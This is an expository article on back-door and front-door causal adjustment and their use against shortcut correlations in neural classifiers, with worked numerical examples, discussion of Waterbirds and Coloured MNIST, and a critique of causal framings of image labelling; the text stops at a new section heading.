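# Front-door and back-door adjustment in neural classifiers: removing dataset confounding and shortcut correlations

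## Shortcuts, confounding and the two adjustment formulas

Back-door adjustment and front-door adjustment are two formulas from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. Each computes, from observational data, the distribution an experiment would have produced, as long as certain assumptions about causes hold. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published both in the 1990s. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted them because classifiers often rely on features that merely accompany a label in the training data, and fail when that pairing changes. In principle, a network that approximated one of the two formulas should rely less on such features.

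### The waterbirds problem

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each image shows a bird cut from one photo collection and pasted onto a background from another, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) defines waterbirds as seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds as all other species. It lists the water backgrounds as ocean and natural lake scenes, and the land backgrounds as bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

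A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images and half of the test images right. The background is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once the setting changes. This change of setting is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data people use the model on.

Ordinary training does little to discourage the shortcut. Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training set. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, a little over 1%, so mistakes on them hardly affect the average. Overall accuracy hides these mistakes too, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. In *Towards Group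 Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ERM reached 60% on the minority images of Waterbirds, against 83% for a training method that had the background label of every image. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) points out that both the pairing of birds with backgrounds and the share of each kind of bird change between the Waterbirds training and target data.

### Causal graphs and interventions

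Some researchers describe shortcut correlations as confounding. A confounder C is a common cause of the input X and the label Y that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. In ordinary wildlife photographs, habitat is a confounder because a lake makes the bird more likely to be a duck and also puts water in the picture. In the Waterbirds dataset, the same pattern was created artificially. X and Y then correlate through both the bird's appearance and the habitat, and their joint distribution alone does not show how much each contributes.

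A causal graph makes such a story checkable. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one node to another represents a direct causal influence. Confounding has the structure X ← C → Y, alongside the arrow X → Y whose strength we want to know. (It is debatable whether a picture causes its label at all, and drawing that arrow assumes that it does.) Pearl pointed out in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since leaving one out means assuming that there is no direct influence.

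Pearl assigns each node an equation that expresses its variable as a function, of any form, of its parents in the graph and a random disturbance. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x by outside action. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged, which removes all arrows into X from the graph. P(Y | do(x)) is the resulting distribution of Y, whereas P(Y | x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X equals x. The two differ under confounding because observing X = x provides evidence about C that setting X to x does not.

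With enough data and a flexible enough network, ERM with the usual log loss approaches P(Y | x) for the training distribution, including the shortcut. The background adds little to that probability when the bird is large and sharp, but it can determine the prediction when the bird is small or blurred, or when the network has learned better features for backgrounds than for birds. Replacing P(Y | x) with P(Y | do(x)) as the target is meant to remove the background's contribution.

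Measuring P(Y | do(x)) directly requires an intervention. Without one, the effect can be computed only if it is identifiable, meaning that the observed distribution and the assumed causal graph together determine it. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that fit the graph and produce the same observed distribution but different values of the effect.

### Back-door adjustment

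Suppose first that somebody has recorded C. By the rules of probability,

P(Y | x) = Σ_c P(Y | x, c) P(c | x).

Back-door adjustment keeps the predictions and changes the weights:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(Y | x, c) P(c).

The adjusted probability differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in using P(c) in place of P(c | x). In the bird example, the ordinary conditional probability weights "lake" by how often pictures like this one come from lakes. The adjusted probability weights it by how common lakes are in the whole collection, so the habitat weights are the same for every picture, whatever its background.

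A small numerical model makes the size of the difference visible. Let C be 0 or 1 with equal chance. X equals 1 with probability 0.8 when C = 1 and 0.2 when C = 0. X influences an intermediate variable Z, which equals 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.1 when X = 0. Finally, P(Y=1 | Z, C) = 0.1 + 0.3Z + 0.5C. Averaging over Z for the moment gives the chance that Y = 1 for each combination of X and C:

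| P(Y=1 \| x, c) | C = 1 | C = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

At either value of C, moving X from 0 to 1 raises P(Y=1) by 0.24. In the raw data, C equals 1 in four out of five cases with X = 1, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.77. Among cases with X = 0 the proportions reverse, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.23. The observed gap of 0.54 is more than twice the effect. Weighting both values of C by one half, as the back-door formula requires, gives 0.62 for X = 1 and 0.38 for X = 0, a difference of 0.24.

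Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which adjustment variables make the formula valid. A back-door path is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The adjustment variables must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of X. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path when the variable is in the middle of a chain (A → B → D) or is a common cause (A ← B → D). A common effect (A → B ← D) already blocks the path, and conditioning on B, or on something B causes, opens it.

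Adjusting for more variables can create bias. Huber (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, gives the standard example of a variable that shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y. This variable causes no bias unless we adjust for it, which makes the two hidden causes correlated.

Adjustment removes the dependence on how C and X were associated in the training data, but it doesn't protect against every shift. The formula still contains P(c), so if lakes become rarer, P(Y | do(x)) changes as well.

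The formula is often hard to apply in practice because it needs the values of C. Photographs seldom come with a list of everything that influenced both the scene and the label, and the effect of X on Y cannot be identified from X and Y alone. The figures 0.77 and 0.23 fit the model above, where X contributes 0.24, but they fit equally well a model where C has no influence on Y and X by itself raises the chance of Y from 0.23 to 0.77. More data on X and Y cannot distinguish the two models.

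### Front-door adjustment

The front-door formula gets round this by using a third observed variable, the mediator Z, through which all of X's effect on Y passes. The graph is X → Z → Y, with a hidden C that points to both X and Y. Pearl's example has smoking as X, lung cancer as Y, the tar in a person's lungs as Z, and as C an unmeasured genotype that causes cancer and also a craving for nicotine. Three conditions must hold:

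1. Z carries all of X's effect on Y, so that every directed path from X to Y goes through Z.
2. There is no open back-door path from X to Z.
3. X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

In the tar example, this means that smoking causes cancer only through tar, that no hidden factor affects both smoking and tar, and that any hidden factor linking tar and cancer does so only through smoking. The genotype may influence both smoking and cancer, however strongly, but it can affect tar only through smoking.

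The derivation begins with the effect of X on Z. The only back-door path between them is X ← C → Y ← Z. Two arrows meet at Y, which closes the path, so seeing X = x and setting X to x have the same consequences for Z:

P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).

Next comes the effect of Z on Y. Here a back-door path is open, namely Z ← X ← C → Y. Since X lies on it and X is observable, X can serve as the adjustment variable, in the place where C stood in the earlier formula:

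P(Y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(Y | z, x′) P(x′).

The weights are the plain frequencies P(x′) because Z comes after X, and setting Z leaves X as it was.

Because Z carries the whole effect, setting X to x changes Y only by changing the distribution of Z. Weighting the effect of each z by how often x produces it joins the two steps:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | z, x′) P(x′).

X appears here in two roles. The value under study, x, enters only through P(z | x). The other, x′, ranges over all values of X, weighted by their frequency in the population, and does not depend on x. Pearl remarked that the result contradicts the common statistical advice never to adjust for anything the treatment affects. Here the analyst must measure such a variable and adjust in two stages instead of one.

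Averaging over X removes the confounder C even though C is never measured. Given x′, Z holds no further information about C, and Y depends only on Z and C, so P(Y | z, x′) = Σ_c P(Y | z, c) P(c | x′). Weighting by P(x′) and summing over x′ turns P(c | x′) into P(c), which gives Σ_c P(Y | z, c) P(c), the back-door average over C. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows the same cancellation in a regression setting. The expected outcome in each treatment group contains a term for the hidden variable's average in that group, and averaging over the groups in their observed proportions brings the term to zero.

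### The example with the confounder hidden

Now delete the column for C from the numerical model. The data on X, Z and Y still give P(z | x), and they give four cells for Y:

| P(Y=1 \| z, x) | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Z = 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

(The top left cell, for instance, is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, because C equals 1 in 80% of the cases with X = 1. The analyst sees only the 0.8.) X takes its two values equally often, so the inner sum is a simple average along each row: 0.65 for Z = 1 and 0.35 for Z = 0. The outer sum weights these by how often each value of X produces each value of Z:

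P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.38

These are the values that back-door adjustment gave with C in plain view.

In the table's Z = 1 row, Y is much more common with X = 1 than with X = 0, although X has no direct influence on Y in this model. The gap comes entirely from C. An analyst who tested for full mediation by checking whether X still predicts Y within each level of Z would therefore wrongly reject it. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) formalizes this check as a joint test of full mediation and of the absence of certain hidden common causes, so a failed test does not by itself show which assumption is violated.

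The calculation also depends heavily on rare cases. Only 5% of the population has Z = 1 and X = 0, but that group gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the weight in the answer for X = 1. In a sample of 1,000, about 50 cases would get that much weight.

### When a condition fails

An adjustment formula is undefined if it conditions on a combination of values that cannot occur. Positivity is the requirement that every combination the formula conditions on has nonzero probability, which for the front-door formula means every pair (x, z). Pearl's 1995 definition of identifiability included this requirement by considering only distributions that give every combination nonzero probability, and his later work listed it separately.

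If Z copies X exactly in the example, two of the four cells are empty, and the data show only that Y = 1 in 80% of cases when X and Z are both 1, and in 20% when both are 0. At least two models that satisfy the three graph conditions produce these figures. With the original equation for Y, the effect of X is 0.3. In another model, C has no influence on Y, P(Y=1 | Z) = 0.2 + 0.6Z, and the effect is 0.6. The effect can therefore be identified only if the mediator varies for reasons other than X, which is a concern for any mediator that a network computes from its input. Bellemare and Bloem (2020) explain in *The Paper of How* that, for smoking, some of the tar must come from other sources, such as pollution, and some smokers must have no tar.

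Unlike empty cells, a causal path missing from the assumed graph usually doesn't show up in the data. If X also has a small direct influence on Y in the example, so that P(Y=1 | X, Z, C) = 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.3Z + 0.5C, the true interventional probabilities become 0.72 and 0.38, a difference of 0.34. The front-door formula gives no sign of a problem but returns 0.67 and 0.43, a difference of 0.24, because it measures only the part of the effect that passes through Z.

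Bellemare and Bloem tested how violating the front-door conditions affects the estimate, using simulations with 100,000 observations each. When every condition held, the true effect was 0.250, the front-door estimate was 0.254, and a naive regression of Y on X that ignored the confounder gave 0.454. They then let X act through two separate mediators and left one out of the analysis. The true effect was 0.500, and the front-door estimate of 0.246 was further off than the naive estimate of 0.703. In a third set of simulations, the hidden variable also influenced the mediator. The front-door estimate was biased but still better than the naive one until the hidden variable's direct influence on the mediator reached about twice its indirect influence through X. Beyond that point, the front-door estimate was worse. Researchers can't compute this ratio from real data because they don't observe the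 hidden variable.

The front-door conditions need to hold only among cases that share the same measured background variables, as Huber notes. The analyst applies the formula within each such group and averages the results. The conditions can also sometimes be tested. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) builds tests around an "anchor", a variable that precedes the treatment, is associated with it and does not directly cause the outcome. If the front-door graph is right, an anchor implies a particular constraint on the observed data. Without an anchor or some other restriction, data on X, Z and Y cannot refute the assumptions.

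### Estimating the formula from data

In the example, we can estimate the formula by counting. Counting fails when Z is continuous or has many dimensions, because the formula then requires integrating over the probability density of Z given x, and high-dimensional densities are hard to fit.

Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, avoid the density altogether. They first train a network to predict Y from X and Z, in a restricted form:

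g(x, z) = wᵀ(φ(x) ⊗ ψ(z)).

Here φ and ψ are learned feature vectors, ⊗ collects all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other, and w is a weight vector. The front-door formula averages g over x′, drawn from the whole population, and z, drawn from its distribution given x. Because the two draws are independent and g is linear in each feature vector, this average equals g evaluated at the average features. The mean of φ over the training set therefore replaces the sum over x′, and the expected value of ψ(Z) given x replaces the sum over z. A second network learns this expected value by regression on x.

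Xu and Gretton proved that the resulting estimate converges to the true effect. In their experiments, some of which used images as the treatment, it did better than earlier methods, including ones with fixed features. The proof assumes a form of positivity, which requires every pair of treatment and mediator values to have a nonzero probability of occurring. For continuous variables, the guarantee also weakens as the number of dimensions grows.

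Biostatisticians have mostly concentrated instead on treatments with two values. They fit separate models for the outcome, the treatment and the mediator, combine them through the formula, and then correct for the leading error that the fitted models introduce. Fulcher and colleagues devised the first efficient estimator of this kind. It is doubly robust, which means that it converges on the right answer if either the mediator model is correct or the outcome and treatment models both are. Guo and colleagues point out that it requires the mediator's density, handles only one mediator, and can return impossible values, such as a probability above 1. Their own estimators replace the density with ratios or regressions, so they can handle several mediators of different types. One version uses targeted minimum loss-based estimation, which adjusts the fitted models themselves and keeps the estimates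 within the outcome's possible range.

*Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2025) extends front-door estimation to exposures and mediators that change over time, and applies the method to a trial on peanut allergy in infants. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (Jung, 2025) estimates effects that differ between kinds of case, for a binary treatment and a binary mediator. Its test case is the effect of seat-belt laws on deaths, with actual belt use as the mediator. Jung also notes that the neural estimator of Xu and Gretton, unlike a debiased estimator, does not guarantee that errors in its component models enter only in second-order terms, such as the product of two errors, which shrink quickly as the models improve.

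### Why convincing applications are rare

The tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes front-door adjustment as rarely used in practice and recommends it for its conceptual value. The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth doubted one of its assumptions in a published comment on the 1995 paper in which Pearl introduced the formula. They wrote that situations where one could confidently assume that the hidden variable does not directly influence the mediator "seem likely to be exceptional".

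The assumptions behind the smoking example have also proved hard to defend. The economist Guido Imbens reviewed the dispute in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). The statistician David Freedman had objected that the genotype might also affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer by routes other than tar, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens added that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer. Pearl deferred to cancer specialists on whether the graph is right. Imbens's main objection was that if nobody who uses this favourite example will defend its assumptions, many better examples are unlikely to exist.

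Imbens knew of no economic study that explicitly relied on front-door adjustment and met its conditions. The closest was a study by Glynn and Kashin, with signing up for a job-training programme as X and actually enrolling as Z, but they said the assumptions would not hold. There have since been a few examples in medicine. Breum and colleagues cite a study of mobile stroke units, ambulances equipped to treat strokes on the way to hospital, in which the mediator was the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment. Another study examined the effect of chronic pain on mortality, with opioid prescriptions as the mediator.

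The most fully argued application so far concerns tips on Uber and Lyft rides. In *The Paper of How*, a reworked version of the 2020 study, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) analysed 95.6 million rides in Chicago in 2019. X is whether the passenger agreed to share the car for a lower fare, Z is whether another passenger actually shared the ride, and Y is the tip. Passengers who agreed to share tipped on 8.7% of rides and the others on 20.4%. Thrifty people are presumably more likely to agree to share and also tip less, but the data do not record thrift.

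The case is credible because of how Z is determined. After a passenger agrees to share, an algorithm looks for someone going the same way at the same time, and about 30% of those who agreed rode alone anyway. Bellemare and colleagues argue that, for a given fare, route and two-hour time slot, whether a match is found is as good as random. Sharing seems to have little effect even in the raw figures, where passengers who had agreed to share tipped on 8.6% of rides with company and 9.2% of rides alone. With the controls, nearly all of the difference in tipping comes from who chooses to share rather than from sharing itself.

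Even here one cell is empty, because a passenger who declines to share never ends up sharing. The estimate therefore covers only the passengers who agreed to share, not all riders. Bellemare and colleagues suggest looking in the technology industry for similar cases, in which a user makes the first choice and an algorithm determines what follows.

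## What it means to intervene on an image

In the study of ride tips, the intervention is easy to picture. A passenger who would have declined to share the car agrees to share it. When X is a photograph and Y is the label "waterbird", it is much less clear what setting X would involve or whether it would change Y. The case for training a classifier to estimate P(Y | do(X)) depends on the answers to both questions.

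### The argument for the causal effect

In *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023) treat shortcuts as non-causal paths between image and label, and describe two. One runs through hidden features specific to a domain (a source of data with its own distribution). If most giraffes in a set of art paintings share a texture, a model may take the texture for a sign of giraffes. The other path runs through hidden features that don't depend on the domain. For example, a model that associates grey with elephants could misclassify a grey dog.

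The second premise is that the causal effect of the image on the label stays the same when only the process that produces the images changes. It seems to follow that a classifier meant for new domains should estimate this effect rather than P(Y | X). This reasoning is common. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) write that most causal methods in the field are designed to reduce reliance on spurious correlations by accounting for confounding.

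Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, give the argument its most explicit form. Two hidden sources produce the image in their model. One is a set of nuisance factors U, such as the background. The other is a "concept vector", which holds ideas such as "flippers" and "wing" and takes the place of the confounder C. The equations are

X = f_X(U, C) and Y = f_Y(X, C),

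where f_Y may stand for a person labelling the picture. One more node, S, points to X and marks what differs between domains. The function f_X and the distribution of U may change, so that waterbirds which mostly appeared over water now appear over land. The labelling function f_Y and the distribution of C stay fixed.

With an asterisk for the target domain, the three propositions are:

1. P*(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X), so the ordinary classifier does not carry over.
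2. P*(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | do(X)), so the causal effect does.
3. P(Y | do(X)) is not identifiable from this graph and the joint distribution of X and Y.

The first two propositions follow from the path S → X ← C → Y. X is a common effect, so conditioning on it opens the path and lets the domain affect the prediction. Setting X removes both arrows into X, which leaves the domain with no connection to Y. The graph shows only that the conditional probabilities can differ, since they would be equal if the labeller ignored C. The third proposition is the problem from the earlier numerical example, where two models with different effects fitted the same data on X and Y.

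In this graph, the background affects Y only through X, so it is not the confounder. It predicts the label because pictures with water tend to come with the waterbird concept, which the labeller can also consult directly. In the graph that Nguyen and colleagues use, by contrast, the domain-specific features themselves point to the label.

Even if the graph is correct, a quantity can be the same in every domain and still predict badly in one of them. If we reverse the association between C and X in the earlier numerical model, so that X equals 1 with probability 0.2 when C = 1 and 0.8 when C = 0, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is still 0.62. But the label is now 1 in only 0.2 × 0.87 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 47% of cases with X = 1, and in 53% of cases with X = 0. A classifier that picked the likelier label according to the interventional probabilities would be right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The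 interventional probabilities are guaranteed to match the conditional probabilities in the target domain when X and C are independent there.

Mao and colleagues call P(Y | do(X)) a surrogate for P*(Y | X), which seems the right word. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, it makes no sense to expect one predictor to have the lowest loss in every domain when a hidden variable confounds the outcome.

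### When annotators see only the picture

People labelled many image collections by looking at the pictures, so these collections may have no confounding to remove. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) remarked in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is "already causal data", as is any standard vision dataset, because the labels come from an experimental setting and not from nature. Showing somebody an image and recording the answer is an intervention on X.

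The annotator's answer may depend on their mood as well as on the image, but it depends on where the photographer stood only as far as the picture shows it. There is therefore no arrow from C to Y, nothing confounds X and Y, and P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | x) for every image x that occurs. Adjustment has no effect here because P(Y | x, c) is the same for every c, so averaging it over c returns P(Y | x) whatever the weights.

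C can confound X and Y only if it varies from picture to picture and reaches the annotator by some route other than the picture, such as a caption or a location tag. Mao and colleagues say that the annotator brings a conceptual understanding of waterbirds to the task, but that general idea is the same for every picture, and a constant cannot make X and Y correlate.

An annotator may also rely on the background. If the bird is tiny and people answer "waterbird" because they see a lake, then the lake is a cause of the label, and P(Y | do(x)) includes its effect. Chalupka and colleagues make a similar point about a barometer. Moving the needle does not change the weather, but seeing the needle may cause someone to pack an umbrella.

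*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues that annotation is a causal process. Dataset makers often use several annotators per image to make the answer nearly deterministic, so P(label | pixels) should be stable and ERM should do well. Classifiers can still learn shortcuts from such data, and the students list possible reasons. The new images may lie outside the range of the training images, the network may have too many parameters for the number of examples, or it may be too limited to represent the right rule. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues had already warned about the first problem in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). Even when P(Y | X) is the same in training and test, learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well only where training inputs are common.

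When a network has too many parameters, many functions fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example in which Y is a million times its cause, and a second input, an effect of Y, is a million times Y multiplied by a factor that varies between environments (the paper's word for domains). Predicting Y from the cause requires a coefficient of a million, while predicting it from the effect requires a coefficient of about a millionth. A procedure that favors small coefficients produces a predictor that uses the effect and fails when the factor changes.

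*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves a stronger result for linear models. Gradient descent on the log loss produces models that depend more on an imperfect shortcut than on a feature that determines the label perfectly, even though a model could reach zero loss without the shortcut. The cause is a built-in preference for the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The paper suggests favoring equal margins on all examples instead, since the perfect feature alone produces them.

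The same freedom exists in a real network trained on Waterbirds. Mao and colleagues' ordinarily trained baseline classified 100% of the training images correctly, including the rare waterbirds on land, so the labels provided no further training signal to use the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was only 52%.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is confounding, P(Y | X) itself contains the shortcut, and even unlimited data of the same kind won't help. If the problem is underdetermination, P(Y | X) is the right target but the network has learned a poor approximation of it, so more varied images or a different training preference could be enough.

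### When the label comes before the picture

Other datasets have the opposite order. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a person intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the movement produces the image. A classifier that recovers the digit infers the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf hold in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal. Later work often assumes this order too. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) models the image as a function of several label variables and some unobserved factors, and *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) includes Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, among its anticausal datasets.

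If the label causes the image, setting the image has no influence on the label. Retouching the scan of a 7 does not change what the writer meant, and painting a tumour out of an X-ray does not cure the patient. The intervention removes the arrow from Y to X, and what remains is

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y).

With ten equally common digits, a perfect estimate of the causal effect would assign each digit a probability of 0.1 for every image, so it would be useless as a classifier.

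Waterbirds itself arguably belongs here. The dataset's makers took birds that already had species labels and pasted them onto backgrounds chosen based on those labels. Editing the finished composite would not change the recorded species, so the interventional distribution, taken literally, is the overall share of waterbirds, whatever the image shows.

Coloured MNIST, another common test, mixes the two directions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives digits 0–4 a preliminary label of 0 and digits 5–9 a label of 1, then flips the label in 25% of cases. It then colours images with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but switches the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The shape therefore influences the label, which in turn influences the colour.

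P(Y | X) changes across these environments. By Bayes' rule, a red image of a low digit has label 1 with probability 0.57 in the first training environment, 0.75 in the second and 0.04 in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% maximum possible with the flipped labels.

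*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds a version without this problem. The association between colour and label can be the same in both versions, so tabulating colours against labels would not distinguish them. The new version computes the label from the greyscale digit, picks the colour by a fair coin toss, and then keeps or discards each image with a probability that depends on whether colour and label match. If the labelling is deterministic, P(Y | X) stays the same in every environment, however strongly selection ties colour to label.

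The main empirical argument for the anticausal view comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a method learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. If images cause labels, and the labelling mechanism is independent of which images occur, extra unlabelled images contain no information about P(Y | X) and should not help. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed results from three earlier studies to test this idea. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites the many experiments in which unlabelled images did help as evidence that labels cause images. This inference assumes, among other things, that image and label have no hidden common cause.

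*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* prefers a third view, in which hidden "Nature Variables" C cause both the image X and the label Y. This reduces to the anticausal view if the labels track C closely, and to the causal view if the images do. The paper argues against the purely causal view on the grounds that the mappings networks learn are often unstable across domains and easy to fool. That objection seems weak, because the causal view concerns the true P(Y | X), and underdetermination would explain why networks learn something else. The third view still doesn't make P(Y | do(x)) a useful target. Its graph is X ← C → Y, with no arrow from X to Y, so P(Y | do(x)) again equals P(Y).

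### Setting every pixel at once

Suppose now that the image does influence the label and that a confounder influences both. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention in this case as a visual manipulation, which changes the pixels to those of a chosen image and leaves everything else unchanged, including any hidden variables that produced the original. The resulting distribution of Y has the back-door form, with the hidden confounders in place of C.

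Their example uses images of bars. One hidden coin toss determines whether the image contains a vertical bar, and another determines whether it contains a horizontal bar. An observer's behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and directly on the first coin toss. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but drawing a vertical bar into an image does not change the coin toss, so it does not change the behaviour. In principle, the interventional distribution therefore does not depend on the shortcut, which here is the vertical bar.

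P(Y | do(x)) is hard to compute from a fixed dataset because intervening on the whole image sets the background along with the bird. For a picture x of a duck on a lake, back-door adjustment needs P(Y | x, c) with c equal to "forest" as well as "lake". But x contains a lake, and no picture with those exact pixels came from a forest. Positivity therefore fails for nearly every image, much as it failed in the earlier example where the mediator copied X.

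We can get around this by splitting the image into bird and habitat. Ducks occasionally appear in forests, so there is some data for estimating a probability that conditions on the two separately. But this requires first identifying which features belong to the bird, which was most of the original problem. Mao and colleagues handle this step by explicitly assuming that each image decomposes into causal and spurious factors.

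The causal and spurious features of an image cannot always be separated cleanly. Chalupka and colleagues point out that pixels make up these features, as atoms make up a table, rather than causing them. Two features, such as the average brightness and the presence of a certain shape, can share pixels. Chalupka and colleagues therefore define an intervention on the causal feature as a change to the image that alters this feature and keeps the spurious one fixed, and they accept that this is sometimes impossible.

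Chalupka and colleagues also found a way to learn the causal feature, but it requires experiments. They first group the images by P(Y | x). They proved that in almost all models of the type they study, images in the same group also have the same causal effect, so one experiment per group is enough. In a simulation with bars, they trained a network to edit images so that the behaviour would change. Its edits failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% after 20 rounds of experiments. For handwritten digits, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge the edited images.

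If no experiments are run, other information has to take their place. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the central question of causal representation learning is whether the hidden factors behind an observation can be recovered from observations alone or with help, such as data from several environments or paired samples. An ordinary set of labelled photographs doesn't include either of these kinds of data.

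### Intervening on the background instead

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ask how the prediction would change if only an irrelevant attribute A had been different, rather than asking about P(Y | do(X)). A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′, where X(a) is the input that would have occurred with A set to a. For Waterbirds, the prediction for a given bird must be the same whether the background is water or land.

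Counterfactual inputs are never observed, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can test as long as the dataset records A. The conditions depend on the causal direction:

| Structure | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | Predictions are independent of A among cases with the same label |
| Input causes label; A and Y share a hidden cause | Predictions are independent of A overall |

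Training with the wrong condition can make a classifier less accurate. A classifier that got every Waterbirds training image right would satisfy the first condition but violate the second, because waterbirds, and therefore correct predictions of "waterbird", are much more common in the water pictures. A training penalty based on the second condition would penalize the network for these correct predictions. Veitch and colleagues stress that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy the right condition and still respond to the background.

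The causal direction between input and label also determines what invariance guarantees in a new domain. They consider domains that share the causal graph and the overall frequency of each label but differ in how A and Y are associated. If the label causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in the training domain also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new domain. If the input causes the label and a hidden variable confounds A and Y, the same guarantee needs extra assumptions, including that the relevant part of the input and the hidden variable have additive effects on Y.

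### Which way the arrow points

Mao and colleagues anticipated the anticausal objection. They note that earlier work on image generation often treated labels as causes of images, and say they deliberately reversed the arrow because people produce labels by looking at images. In their survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) also prefer to say that pixels cause annotators to label an image in a certain way.

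This is a good reply for collections that people labelled by eye, but the more completely the picture determines the label, the less a hidden path from C to Y can contribute. Y can plausibly depend on both X and C only when the labeller knows something that the input doesn't show. Product reviews, an example from Veitch and colleagues, fit better than photographs. X is the text of a review, and Y is the number of readers who marked it as helpful. Books may attract more cheerful reviewers and more generous voters, so the type of product confounds X and Y, while the text also affects Y.

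Liu and colleagues noticed that papers on adjustment often change the meaning of "causal feature" partway through. In their survey's main graph, causal features are hidden factors that generate the image X and determine the label Y. Back-door adjustment is hard to apply there because those factors are unobserved. The adjustment papers implicitly treat the causal feature as information "conveyed in and decoded from X". This reverses the arrow between feature and image and produces the chain from X through the feature to Y that the adjustment formulas require.

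A feature that a network decodes from an image does not necessarily cause anything. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives an example from brain recordings. One brain feature influences a second, and a hidden brain state influences both the second feature and the person's response. Both features help predict the response, but neither causes it.

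Some descriptions also blur the distinction between the label and the network's output. Nguyen and colleagues explain the arrow from X to Y as the way an image's semantics "lead to the prediction of a label". If Y is the prediction, the arrow certainly exists, but nothing confounds X and Y, because the image is the network's only input.

The word "spurious" has a similar double meaning. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates correlations that are not causal from correlations that are not robust. In its example, reviews of pizza tend to be positive and reviews of sushi negative, although changing the dish named in a review would not change its sentiment. This correlation is not causal, and it is probably not robust either, since it could easily reverse elsewhere. Accuracy under distribution shift measures only robustness, so a method can score well without estimating a causal effect.

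## Confounder dictionaries for back-door adjustment

Photographs rarely come with the values of C that back-door adjustment needs, but some text datasets include something close to them, and these give an idea of what the formula can achieve.

### When somebody has recorded the confounder

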